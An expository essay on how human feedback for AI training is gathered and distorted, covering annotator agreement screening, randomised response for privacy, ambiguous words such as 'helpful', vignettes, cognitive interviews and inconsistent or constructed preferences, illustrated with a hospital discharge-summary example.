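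*I Work in Hollywood* (Fowler, 2026) is a screenwriter's account of taking 20 AI training contracts on five platforms in eight months. On one project, she had to grade an assistant's responses from 1 to 5 and justify each grade. She says the project manager praised the raters' creative minds but wanted them to copy their justifications word for word from the scoring guidelines, because original thought might throw the model off. Justifications copied this way would agree with the guidelines whatever the raters thought, so they would hide any disagreement. This is one writer's account, and she openly hates the work.

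Agreement checks also penalize annotators whose answers differ from a key the researchers wrote or from the majority of other annotators' answers. Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that when OpenAI selected annotators for its 2022 model InstructGPT, it tended to reject candidates who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. A candidate whose honest answers match the researchers' on 70 of 100 items could reach 75% by correctly guessing what they would say and changing five answers, which would hide five of her real disagreements with them.

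A lower agreement threshold does less harm because it catches people who click without reading but would exclude few honest dissenters. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) needed ratings of dialogues and excluded workers who agreed with experts on fewer than 30% of hidden test items. For *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), eight annotators labelled each Reddit post as for Brexit, against it or neither, and the researchers discarded the work of anyone who matched the majority of the other seven less than 25% of the time.

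A worker who doesn't know exactly what will get her work rejected will still want to be cautious. The dialogue study also accepted only workers with a 100% approval rate over at least 1,000 submissions. Taken literally, this means a single rejection in a thousand would exclude a worker. However, according to *Brexit Means Brexit*, many requesters on Amazon's Mechanical Turk avoid rejecting work because they fear bad reviews, so even careless workers can keep high ratings. Rejection may therefore be less common than workers fear, but a worker whose income depends on her rating is unlikely to risk it.

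In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on annotation, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) describe what they call performative alignment, in which the threat of non-payment makes workers in the Global South suppress the answers their own culture would lead them to give and guess "what the requester wants". They add that projects can reach high agreement scores by eliminating annotators who diverge. Dissent can thus disappear because annotators change their answers or because the project removes those who don't. The review doesn't quantify either effect. To measure how much annotators change their answers, a developer could have them judge the same pairs twice, once under the usual checks and once with a guarantee that nobody will score them.

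Developers can check for effort without punishing dissent. For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues asked annotators to justify 28% of their choices in their own words, and removed people who repeatedly gave poor reasons or pasted them in. An unusual choice with a sensible reason could pass. But giving reasons also reveals something about the person. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) had 30 crowd workers judge whether short texts were fair and say which parts of their identity or background had mattered. They report that the workers' explanations were richer than a label alone, but that there was a tension between this richness and emotional exposure. The nurse might choose the longer summary without hesitation, but pick the other one if she had to explain her choice on the next screen.

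### Whether people tell a machine more

If people hold back because another person is listening, they might say more to a machine. *MimiTalk* (2025) compared interviews led by AI with interviews led by humans and found that people spoke more frankly to the AI, particularly about academic integrity and unethical uses of AI. The emotional give-and-take of the human interviews, however, seemed better at producing new insights.

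*AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) also used AI callers, and two waves of the survey included questions on personal finances, crime and violence. Asked afterwards, most respondents said they were at least as comfortable discussing these topics with an AI interviewer as with a human one. Nobody in the first wave and only six people in the second said they were more comfortable with the AI. These figures probably leave out people who hang up on a machine. Comfort is also only indirect evidence of disclosure, since people can feel comfortable and still lie.

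Laboratory results are less favourable to machines. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025) draws on three experiments, with 26, 27 and 61 participants. Each person answered questions from a human, a small humanoid robot and a smart speaker. The questions were about topics such as student finances, family and health, and the machines followed a script. People raised much the same themes with all three and expressed them in similar ways.

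These results may be compatible. An interviewer can think less of a student for cheating, but is unlikely to for worrying about exams, so using a machine interviewer may matter only when people have something to be ashamed of. People can also raise the same theme more or less candidly. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, recommends them for subjects such as money and sexuality, where people may want to make a good impression, and for interviews that don't depend on follow-up questions.

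For feedback on AI, embarrassment in front of an interviewer may be a smaller problem than worry about who will see or check the answers later. Talking to a machine might help the nurse admit that she can't follow the abbreviations, but it won't protect her from a manager who reads the transcript. A system that records every word may also worry her more than a colleague with a notepad. Most annotators already work alone on a screen, and their answers are still checked for agreement.

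### Hiding each answer while learning the total

In 1965 Stanley Warner proposed randomised response, a method that protects people's privacy even from whoever is asking the questions. Chance decides which question a person answers, and only that person knows which one it was.

Say the hospital wants to know how many nurses find the abbreviations hard to follow. Each nurse draws a card from a bag of ten and shows it to nobody. Seven cards read "I find the abbreviations hard to follow" and three read "I do not find the abbreviations hard to follow". She says only "yes" or "no" to whether her card's statement is true of her, then puts the card back. A "yes" could come from a nurse who struggles and drew one of the seven, or from one who doesn't and drew one of the three.

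If p is the probability of drawing the sensitive statement, then

yes rate = p × share + (1 - p) × (1 - share)

where "share" is the proportion of nurses who struggle. Solving for it gives

share = (yes rate + p - 1)/(2p - 1)

With p = 0.7 and a yes rate of 42%, the share of nurses who need help with abbreviations is (0.42 + 0.7 - 1)/(1.4 - 1) = 0.12/0.4, or about 30%. The hospital learns this share but can't tell which nurses need the help. A nurse who said "yes" has a 50% chance of being one of them.

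The cards that provide this protection also add noise, which makes the estimate less precise. The variance of the estimate is yes rate × (1 - yes rate)/(n × (2p - 1)²), where n is the number of people asked. For a direct question that everyone answers truthfully, it is share × (1 - share)/n. The table compares the two for a true share of 30%.

| p | Yes rate | Chance that a nurse who says "yes" struggles | Nurses needed to match 100 truthful direct answers |
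|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 46% | 39% | 2,957 |
| 0.7 | 42% | 50% | 725 |
| 0.8 | 38% | 63% | 312 |
| 0.9 | 34% | 79% | 167 |

The last column makes the direct question look better than it is, because it assumes truthful answers, and randomised response is meant for cases where people may not give them. If half of the nurses who struggle deny it, a direct question gives an estimate of 15% instead of 30%, however many nurses the hospital asks. Randomised response with p = 0.7 and only 100 nurses has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. That is poor, but it is smaller than the 15-point error and shrinks as more nurses take part. All of this assumes that the nurses understand the procedure, trust it and follow the card.

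Researchers have applied the idea to preference labels, at least in theory. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) analyses a scheme in which each choice stays as it is with probability p and otherwise flips before the developer sees it. Flipping moves every result closer to 50–50. If annotators really pick A 73% of the time, then with p = 0.7 the data show A winning about 59% of the time, and ordinary training would infer a gap of about 0.4 points between the scores instead of 1. Chowdhury and colleagues designed a training objective that corrects for the known rate of flipping, but privacy still adds an error proportional to (1 - p)/(2p - 1), which falls only with the square root of the number of comparisons. They tested the method in simulations on synthetic data, which can't show whether real annotators would answer more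 frankly.

Each annotator also makes many choices. Someone who always picks the more religious of two answers would still appear to pick it about 700 times in 1,000, so anyone could see the pattern. Protecting an annotator's whole record takes much more noise, and *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) shows that randomised response then loses a great deal of accuracy. By contrast, *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (2024) argues that, by one measure, privacy does not slow the fall in errors once a dataset is large enough. However, it guarantees only that nobody can infer a person's choice from the trained system. The developer still receives the true choices, so the guarantee does not help an annotator who is afraid of the developer.

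Randomised response is also hard to combine with agreement checks. With p = 0.7, an annotator who agreed with the researchers on every item would appear to agree on about 70% of items and would fail a 75% threshold.

### Whether an annotator's own view matters

A developer might reply that annotators' private opinions are not its concern, because it hires them to apply a policy. A tax office likewise expects its inspectors to apply the official rates, even if they would have set different ones.

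For some tasks, it is reasonable to check annotators' answers against the researchers' own. In what Coyne calls the extension model, annotators extend the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to decide themselves. The InstructGPT team was open about working this way, and wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". If the task is to pick the answer that best fits company policy, an annotator's opinion of the policy is irrelevant. Agreement is also a sensible check on questions of fact.

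Coyne argues that when annotators provide evidence of a population's preferences, or have the authority to decide on its behalf, developers should avoid both agreement scores and answer keys of their own, because people with different views ought to disagree. He contrasts InstructGPT with research that Anthropic published in 2022. Anthropic's developers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't filter them by agreement, though they did discuss hard cases with the workers in a shared chat channel.

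The reply fails when a developer asks "Which answer do you prefer?", screens annotators' responses as if it had asked about company policy, and presents the result as what people want. Coyne warns that this mismatch can make annotators appear responsible for a system's harms when most of the responsibility remains with the designers. He also allows for an intermediate case, in which the designers aim to follow the community's judgement. An annotator then applies their policy by giving her honest opinion, not by guessing what the designers think.

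Even when the task is only to apply a policy, it can be useful to hear what annotators think of that policy. Suppose the hospital decides that summaries must fit on half a page, and the only drafts that fit leave out the instruction to weigh oneself every morning. The nurse should follow the rule when she compares drafts, but she knows that some patients will come back as emergencies because that instruction is missing. A separate comment box, anonymous and unscored, would let her say so.

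## Using the same words for different things

Suppose the nurse does use that comment box and writes that the half-page summaries aren't helpful. The developer now has an honest opinion from someone who knows the ward, but he can still misread it because he has to guess what she means by "helpful".

People giving feedback sometimes use the same words for different things. Two nurses may both write that a draft is "too long", when one means that it has too many pages and the other that the dose appears too far down. A developer who tallies the comments would wrongly conclude that they agree. The tally can also mislead when people describe the same problem differently. If one nurse writes that a draft is "wordy", another that it "rambles" and a third that it is "too long", the developer may count three complaints instead of one.

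### How rarely two people pick the same word

In the 1980s, people often had to type an exact word to open a file or run a command, and newcomers often typed the wrong one. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (1987), Furnas, Landauer and colleagues measured how often people spontaneously choose the same word for the same thing. In each of the five areas they studied, the chance that two people favoured the same term was below 20%. A system that recognised only its designer's favourite word for each thing would fail 80 to 90% of the time in many common situations.

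An earlier paper, *Statistical Semantics* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1983), explains how the team collected people's words in four areas.

| What people named | Who they were | What they wrote | Chance that two people matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections to a typed text | 48 secretarial and high school students | Instructions to another typist (the researchers kept the main verb) | 7–11% |
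| 50 common items, such as a raisin or Lucille Ball | 337 university students | A description from which someone could guess the item (first content word) | 12% |
| 64 items for sale on a bulletin board | 30 homemakers | The category each item belongs to | 14% |
| 188 recipes | 24 cooks, from novices to cookery teachers | Three to seven key words (the first one) | 18% |

The range for the corrections depends on whether the researchers sorted them into 5 kinds or 25. The chance that two people choose the same word is the sum of the squares of the shares of people who use each word. If half the nurses call a draft "short", 30% call it "brief" and 20% call it "concise", the chance that two nurses picked at random use the same word is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, even though "short" is the clear favourite.

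Cookery teachers writing for other experts chose the same words as each other 11% of the time, compared with 32% for novices writing for novices. Individuals were inconsistent too. Each typist saw every kind of correction twice, but used the same verb both times in only 34% of cases.

All these figures are for single words or short phrases. When 25 other people read the students' full descriptions, which averaged eight words, they guessed the right item about 80% of the time. A developer should therefore learn far more from an annotator's sentence than from a one-word tag.

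The vocabulary problem is also less serious than it was, since a current language model can easily recognise that "wordy" and "rambles" are the same complaint. But when two nurses both write "too long" and mean different things, the model has little way to tell what each one means unless they write more.

Furnas and colleagues also found people using the same word for different things. Their typists wrote "change" 60 times for replacing text, 41 times for transposing it, 30 times each for inserting and moving it, and 22 times for deleting it. In all four areas studied, the words people used most tended to be slightly worse at singling out one thing, with correlations between -0.16 and -0.30. The tendency is weak, but annotation forms rely on some of the most common words of praise, such as "helpful", "clear" and "honest".

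### What people mean by the truth

Truthfulness sounds easy to agree on. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed what 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote in the survey behind the PRISM dataset. Respondents had to imagine instructing an AI language model how to behave and describe, in two to five sentences, the traits it should always show, anything they didn't want to see, and how it should adapt to different contexts. Their answers averaged 40 words.

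To count what people asked for, the researchers labelled each answer with the values it mentioned. They adapted the labels from ValueCompass, a list of values that builds on the Schwartz theory of basic values. They added two labels for topics that respondents often raised (whether the AI should seem human, and whether it should seek a relationship with the user) and modified three others. A request for a value scored 1, a mixed or unclear mention scored 0, and a request for its opposite scored -1. One researcher labelled every answer, a language model did the same separately, and a second person labelled a tenth of them. The counts below use the first researcher's labels.

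| Value | For | Mixed | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Helpfulness, friendship and love | 348 | 8 | 6 |
| Utility | 334 | 0 | 0 |
| Politeness | 331 | 4 | 4 |
| Seeming human | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Guardrails on content | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Influencing users, including through bias | 12 | 5 | 265 |

49% of respondents asked for truthfulness, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other value. Most of that 49% used only a word such as "factual" or "accurate". Those who said more had different things in mind. Some wanted the AI to gather facts from all sides and let them form their own opinion. Others wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts, and a smaller group mentioned procedures such as peer review. Many wanted the AI to admit when it wasn't sure. Some wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular, and complained of political correctness or censorship.

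An answer that gives the expert consensus, with sources, will satisfy a person who trusts experts but may look like a cover-up to someone who suspects that experts suppress unpopular facts. In one PRISM conversation about whether COVID vaccines are safe, the AI's replies were accurate, but the user regarded them as propaganda.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale show that these meanings exist, but they don't count how many people hold each one. The meanings may also conflict less than they seem to. A person who wrote "accurate" might be happy with sources and expert opinion too, but not have thought to mention them. For the same reason, the percentages may understate how many people share a preference. Bond and colleagues' students missed more than half of their own objectives when they had to list them unaided, and the PRISM respondents had only a few sentences in a survey of about 20 questions that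 took a median of 13 minutes. If 22% ask for politeness, some of the other 78% may want it too. The respondents were also all English-speaking crowdworkers, few of them from the Global South.

The coding has weaknesses of its own. Researchers usually measure agreement between coders with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement)/(1 - chance agreement)

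The two human coders' kappa averaged 0.49 across the values, which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe as moderate. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so if two coders agree on 80% of answers and chance would give 60%, kappa is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The first coder had seen the language model's labels before her own full round of coding, and she thinks they made her quicker to notice requests for obedience.

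The two coders had the same trouble with words as the respondents. They disagreed largely because each consistently read certain codes in her own way, including the one for helpfulness, friendship and love. Some requests for a "helpful" AI counted towards that code and others towards utility.

Other disagreements in the survey have little to do with words. Some respondents wanted an AI that comforts them and sounds like a real person, while others found the idea creepy, and the two groups appear to understand each other quite well.

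### Different meanings and different preferences

In psychometrics, the study of how to measure attitudes and abilities, a question that measures different things in different groups shows measurement non-invariance. More exactly, two people from different groups who have the same preference have different chances of giving a particular answer. Ghafouri and colleagues illustrate this with "helpful", which may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite an example from discussions of AI in education. Participants in Nigeria, Germany and Japan all valued accessibility, but those in Nigeria took it to mean the quality of the output, and those in Germany and Japan personalisation.

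In the hospital, two nurses, Joan and Teresa, compare two new draft summaries for the man with heart failure. Draft C runs to two pages and has every test result. Draft D fits on half a page and gives the new dose, the date of the blood test and the instruction to weigh himself. Both nurses would hand him D, but the question on the screen is "Which summary is more helpful?" Joan marks student nurses' paperwork and takes "helpful" to mean complete, so she clicks C. Teresa, who works at the desk where patients collect their papers, thinks a helpful document is a brief one and clicks D. Their answers go into the dataset as a disagreement, even though they would give the patient the same draft.

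Now suppose they agree on the word. Both take "helpful" to mean that this man can manage at home without phoning the ward to ask what the summary means. Joan has talked to him and knows he is a retired engineer who keeps a folder of his results, so she clicks C. Teresa thinks he will give up after the first paragraph, so she clicks D. This time they disagree about what he should get, but their clicks are the same as before.

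The developer needs to know why the annotators disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that personalising the system may be appropriate if annotators have different values, but that the developer should improve the question if they understand it differently. Suppose the question were instead, "Which summary would you give this man as he leaves?" If the nurses had disagreed only about the word's meaning, they would now both click D. If they had disagreed about the man, they would still disagree, and the developer could find out how well he reads or offer different summaries to different patients. If a reward model pools the original clicks, the developer can't use it to distinguish the two situations.

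People can also mean different things when they make the same choice. Joan and Teresa will both pick a draft that is shorter and more complete than a badly padded one, but they will disagree when they see a pair like C and D. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023) describes a real case in which two annotators chose the same category but named different factors in their written explanations.

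Asking the nurses again next month won't reveal the problem. Joan will click C again and Teresa will click D again, because each will still mean what she meant before. Both will have perfect test-retest consistency, which is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question later. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, such answers can reflect genuine preferences, but about a different quality from the one the developer meant to ask about. Repetition can catch an annotator whose understanding of "helpful" shifts from week to week, but her answers would look like those of someone who had changed her mind about the drafts.

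### Finding out what annotators mean

One way to look for the problem is to analyse people's answers. Exam boards use differential item functioning analysis to find questions that are harder for one group of students than for another group of equal ability. The analyst compares people from different groups who answered the other questions similarly, and checks whether they answer the remaining question differently.

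Suppose that several hundred day nurses and as many night nurses each compare ten pairs of drafts, with one full draft and one brief draft in each pair. For nine pairs, the question names a concrete purpose, such as "Which would you rather have in front of you when the patient phones?" For the tenth, the question is which draft is more helpful. The analyst selects the nurses who chose the full draft in six of the nine concrete questions. Since their preferences are about the same, the day and night nurses in this group should answer the tenth question in about the same way.

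If 80% of these day nurses call the full draft more helpful and only 40% of the night nurses do, "helpful" probably means something different on the two shifts. The odds of choosing the full draft are 80/20 = 4 for the day nurses and 40/60 = 0.67 for the night nurses, so the odds ratio is 6. If the word meant the same thing on both shifts, the ratio would be about 1. The analyst then repeats the calculation for nurses who chose the full draft five times, seven times and so on, and combines the results.

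Ghafouri and colleagues note that tests of this kind require data about the annotators and several items on the same quality. The nurses also have to understand the nine concrete questions in the same way. If all ten questions had used the word "helpful", the difference in meaning would have affected every answer, and matching the nurses on their other answers could have hidden it. The analysis finds differences only between groups that somebody thought to compare, so it could miss a difference between Joan and Teresa if they both work days.

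Anchoring vignettes can reveal differences between individuals. These are short descriptions of invented cases, which everyone rates along with the real ones. For example:

> Mr Ellis, 80, is going home after pneumonia. His summary lists his antibiotic, the dose and the last day to take it, but not whom to phone if his fever returns. How complete is this summary, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully)?

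Two more vignettes describe a worse summary, which also leaves out the dose, and a better one, which includes the phone number. Joan and Teresa rate all three summaries and then a real one.

| | Dose and phone number missing | Phone number missing | Nothing missing | Real summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Teresa | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Joan and Teresa both give the real summary a 3, but Joan thinks better of it than Teresa does. Joan rates it above the summary that lacks only a phone number, and Teresa rates it below that one. Their scores for the real summary match because Joan is a stricter marker.

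Strictness is hard to measure unless annotators rate the same cases. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) reports that annotators can differ in strictness even with carefully designed instructions. It found quite a few annotators whose average ratings were unusually high or low. But some of them may have judged correctly and happened to get unusually good or bad images. Vignettes avoid this problem because everyone rates the same ones.

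Vignettes can correct for differences in strictness, but when people mean different things by a word, vignettes can only show that they do. If the form asked how helpful the summaries were, and the vignettes ranged from brief to complete, Joan would rank the longest one highest and Teresa would rank it lowest. Adjusting for strictness can't turn one ranking into the other. The method also assumes that people understand the vignettes in the same way and judge them by the standard they apply to real cases, but a nurse may well be harsher on a draft for a patient she knows than on one for Mr Ellis.

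The developer could also run cognitive interviews, in which a person answers the question aloud and explains how she understood it. The interviewer might ask Joan what she took "helpful" to mean, and what would have made her pick the other draft. Within minutes Joan would be talking about missing results and Teresa about length, and the developer wouldn't have to guess beforehand which groups to compare. Ten such interviews before a project starts cost very little compared with collecting thousands of comparisons, only to find that people may have been answering two different questions.

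*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives an idea of what such conversations can uncover, although it used consensus meetings rather than cognitive interviews. Three annotators rated the demands of various tasks, then discussed every case in which their ratings differed by two points or more until they agreed. Some had misread words or technical terms, mainly those whose main everyday language isn't English. In other cases they lacked the knowledge to judge a hard task, or cultural differences affected their ratings. They couldn't explain a few of their ratings, and may have been tired when they gave them. A cognitive interviewer shouldn't press for agreement, because she wants to learn what Joan means.

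Ten interviews can't show how common each meaning is. People also don't always know what they base their judgments on, and a nurse who can only say that a draft "reads well" may invent a definition because the interviewer seems to want one. It makes sense to use interviews first to find the possible meanings, then vignettes with a larger group to see how common each one is.

### Whether to define the word for them

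Developers can avoid much of this work by giving annotators detailed guidelines that define "helpful" and include examples. This should raise agreement, since people who apply the same definition have less to disagree about. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale expect their coders would have agreed more if they had developed and discussed the list of codes together.

Some datasets have very high agreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of 40,476 human preference judgements, reports a weighted kappa of 0.89. That isn't directly comparable with the PRISM coders' 0.49, because the tasks differ and weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. A high kappa also doesn't show why the annotators agreed. The guidelines may have been clear, one answer in each pair may have been obviously better, or a rule may have removed annotators who disagreed with the rest.

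High agreement can come with worse answers. Suppose the guidelines say that the more helpful summary is the one that covers more of the patient's tests and medicines. Joan and Teresa now both click C, because they are using the developer's meaning of "helpful" instead of their own. Their agreement on this pair has gone from 0 to 100%, but both would still give the man Draft D. One of the two clicks matched that preference before the guidelines, and now neither does.

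This is fine if the hospital has decided that summaries must be complete and wants nurses to check that they are, but it is a mistake if the developer wants to know what nurses prefer. If the developer leaves the word undefined, as Anthropic largely did in the 2022 research that Coyne describes, each worker uses her own meaning, and the developer can't tell from the clicks alone what that meaning was.

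A better form would replace the word with narrower questions, asking which draft leaves out less, which one this man could read in five minutes, and which one the nurse would give him. Joan and Teresa would both answer C, D and D. The first two questions leave little room for different interpretations, much like the testable wording that requirements engineers use. The third still asks for the nurse's own judgement.

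This takes three clicks instead of one, and somebody has to find out which narrower questions to ask. A developer who makes them up alone is using what Furnas and colleagues called the "armchair" method, in which one person guesses which words will suit everyone else. In their data, that guess matched another person's word less than a fifth of the time. Cognitive interviews give the developer a better starting point, since Joan would have mentioned completeness and Teresa would have mentioned length.

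## Giving different answers to the same question

A person may answer even a well-worded question differently at different times. Suppose the developer asks Joan, "Which summary would you give this man as he leaves?" and she picks the half-page Draft D. Three weeks later, the developer asks her the same question about the same patient and the same two drafts, and she picks the two-page Draft C.

She may have meant to pick D again but made a mistake, because she clicked the wrong button or because she was tired and didn't read to the end.

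Someone who gives different answers to the same question may have no opinion, and may have answered only because the form required it. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. It is unlikely when one draft is four times as long as the other, but quite likely when the drafts differ only in whether the heading reads "Discharge summary" or "Summary of discharge".

Her answer may be a constructed preference, which she formed while answering, from whatever the question brought to mind. The first time, a confused patient had just phoned the ward, so she was thinking about brevity. The second time, a family doctor had just complained about missing results, so she was thinking about completeness. She cares about both, but each would lead her to choose a different draft.

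She may instead have changed her mind because she has since learned that out-of-hours doctors treat patients better when they can see the full results. In that case, she will pick C whenever anyone asks from now on.

The dataset looks the same in all four cases, with one click for each draft. The developer would have to keep asking the same question to tell the cases apart.

| Source of the inconsistency | What further repeats would show | What to do with the answers |
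|---|---|---|
| Slip | Nearly always D, with an occasional C | Keep the usual answer |
| Non-attitude | About as many Cs as Ds, in no pattern | Record that she has no view |
| Constructed preference | C or D, depending on what she has in mind | Find out what she was thinking of each time |
| Change of mind | D up to some date and C afterwards | Keep the later answer |

### Opinions that people do not have

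The political scientist Philip Converse made the classic case for non-attitudes in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some questions, such as whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, people's earlier answers poorly predicted their later ones. The answers matched about as well over four years as over two, whereas they should have matched less well over the longer period if people had been gradually changing their minds. Converse concluded that some people held a fixed opinion and the rest were answering more or less at random.

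Later research, summarised by Ghafouri and colleagues, found that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that the results change dramatically when a survey adds an "I don't know" option. Annotators have the same motives, and they also need to finish the task to get paid. But choosing between two texts can be easier than answering an abstract question about housing policy, so Converse's results may not apply to every comparison.

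The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people form their preferences when somebody asks, using the considerations that seem relevant at that moment, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already have. A patient may therefore accept an operation with a "90% survival rate" and refuse one with a "10% mortality rate", although the two phrases give the same information.

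In *Value Elicitation* (1991), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a range of positions on how many views people already hold before researchers ask. At one end is the view that people have well-formed opinions on almost everything and researchers only have to ask properly. In that case, if two wordings produce different answers, at least one wording is faulty. At the other end is the view that people have a few basic values and must work out what these imply for each new question. Both wordings may then be fine, and the person needs help thinking the question through.

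Annotation tasks range from questions people have firm views on to questions they have never considered. A nurse has a firm view on whether a summary should give the right dose, but she may never have thought about whether an AI system should tell a patient that his doctor made a mistake.

### A preference that reverses

Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic demonstrated the best-known case of constructed preferences in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They gave students pairs of bets like this one:

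| | Chance of winning | Prize | Chance of losing | Loss | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | 1% | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | 67% | $2 | $3.94 |

Each bet's average comes from multiplying each amount by its chance and subtracting the loss from the win. For the long shot, that is 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94, almost the same as the other bet's average.

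The students first said which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for. Many picked the safe bet but set a higher price on the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students did this every time they picked the safe bet.

Suppose a student picks the safe bet over the long shot, but would sell the safe bet for $3.80 and the long shot for $6 (these prices are invented). If those prices are what the bets are worth to her, she should also prefer $3.80 to $6. Nobody does, so her choice and her prices can't both come from a single ranking.

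Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that each task draws attention to a different feature of the bet. A price is an amount of money, so people start from the $16 prize and don't lower it enough to account for the risk of losing. When they choose between bets, the 99% chance of winning stands out. Random mistakes would have produced reversals in both directions, but the opposite reversal was much rarer. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

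Checking whether a student gives the same answers over time wouldn't reveal the problem. The student might choose the safe bet over the long shot every week for a year, yet put a higher price on the long shot each time.

### Ratings against choices

Ratings and pairwise comparisons of AI answers could conflict in the same way. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether they do. People scored individual answers from 1 to 7, and annotators also compared the same answers in pairs and could call a pair equal. The researchers then turned the scores into choices, so that an answer with a 5 beat one with a 4.

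Scores and choices matched for only 40.6% of 500 pairs. Bansal and colleagues describe the rest, about 60%, as disagreement, but most of those mismatches involve ties.

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Scores and choices agree | 40.6% |
| One format gives a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The two formats give opposite winners | 14.2% |

Ties are easy to explain, since two decent answers may both deserve a 6 even if one looks slightly better when they are side by side. Opposite winners are more troubling. Both formats produced a winner for 41.5% of the pairs, and the winners differed in about a third of these, compared with the half expected by chance.

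Not all of these are cases of one person reversing a preference, because the scores and the choices may have come from different people. Annotators also disagreed with each other when they used the same format. When Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choices with the majority choice of three others, agreement was only 62.7%, even with half credit when only one of the two was a tie.

But one of their examples resembles the bets. Annotators who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Those who scored each answer on its own marked the dense one down for being dense and for not following the instructions.

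The format also affected which AI system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, used each to pick the best of 64 answers, and measured how often the picks beat a reference model's answers. When people judged by choosing, the reward model trained on choices improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the model trained on choices improved it by 4.3 points and the one trained on ratings by 5.0.

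The language model that wrote these answers was weak even by 2023 standards. Current models produce fewer obviously bad answers, so a seven-point scale would probably yield even more ties. The lesson is to collect feedback in the format closest to how people will use the answers. If a nurse will see one draft at a time and decide whether to send it, her rating of a single draft may matter more than her choice between two.

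### One greeting, three scores

Annotators can also contradict themselves even when the format stays the same. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in two datasets in which people had happened to judge similar material more than once. In PRISM, people scored an AI system's answers on a 100-point scale, and in PluriHarms, they scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The researchers found similar prompts using software that compares the meanings of texts, and called a pair inconsistent if the same annotator's scores differed by 15 points or more.

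| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs with scores 15 or more points apart | 136 | 240 |
| Share | 19.9% | 35.7% |

Neither percentage measures how often people contradict themselves, because similar prompts are not always equivalent. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved the same response. In the others, the annotator may have given a higher score to a better response. The PRISM figure also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include. With the same thresholds but a pool of 43,933 pairs, the figure is 54.9%, and that pool may contain many more different responses to the same prompt.

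The PluriHarms figure is based on only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by up to 100 people. The researchers themselves say that in four of the seven pairs, the two prompts differ in ways that matter. For instance, one prompt is a question about how a school records its pupils' grades, and its partner is about what personal details the school keeps. Their average harm scores were 28 and 51, and people who scored them differently were probably reading carefully.

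The three pairs treated as equivalent are better evidence. On these, 70.8% of people gave scores within 15 points of each other, and 16.7% gave scores more than 30 points apart. In one pair, both versions are about how to push a nuclear reactor past its safe limits, but the first says "ignoring alarms" and the second says "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms". One annotator scored the first version 100 and the second 0.

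The averages help separate random variation from the effect of wording. For a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of people gave the two wordings scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost identical, at 48 and 49. Some people's scores went up and others' went down, as they would if people were guessing or making mistakes. For the reactor, the averages were 80 and 65. The wording moved people's scores in the same direction, so recruiting more annotators wouldn't remove the difference.

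To find out why people contradict themselves, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the PRISM cases to 44 in which the prompt, response and model were identical, and sorted these into four categories.

| Category | Cases | Example, with the scores one person gave |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
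| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | An answer that only repeated the user's question: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 |

The 57% is the share of non-attitudes among 44 cases that the researchers selected because the scores differed by at least 15 points. It leaves out people who gave the same answer a similar score twice, so it is not the share of all annotations that are non-attitudes. If there had been 500 exact repeats in all (an invented number), the 25 non-attitudes would make up 5% of them.

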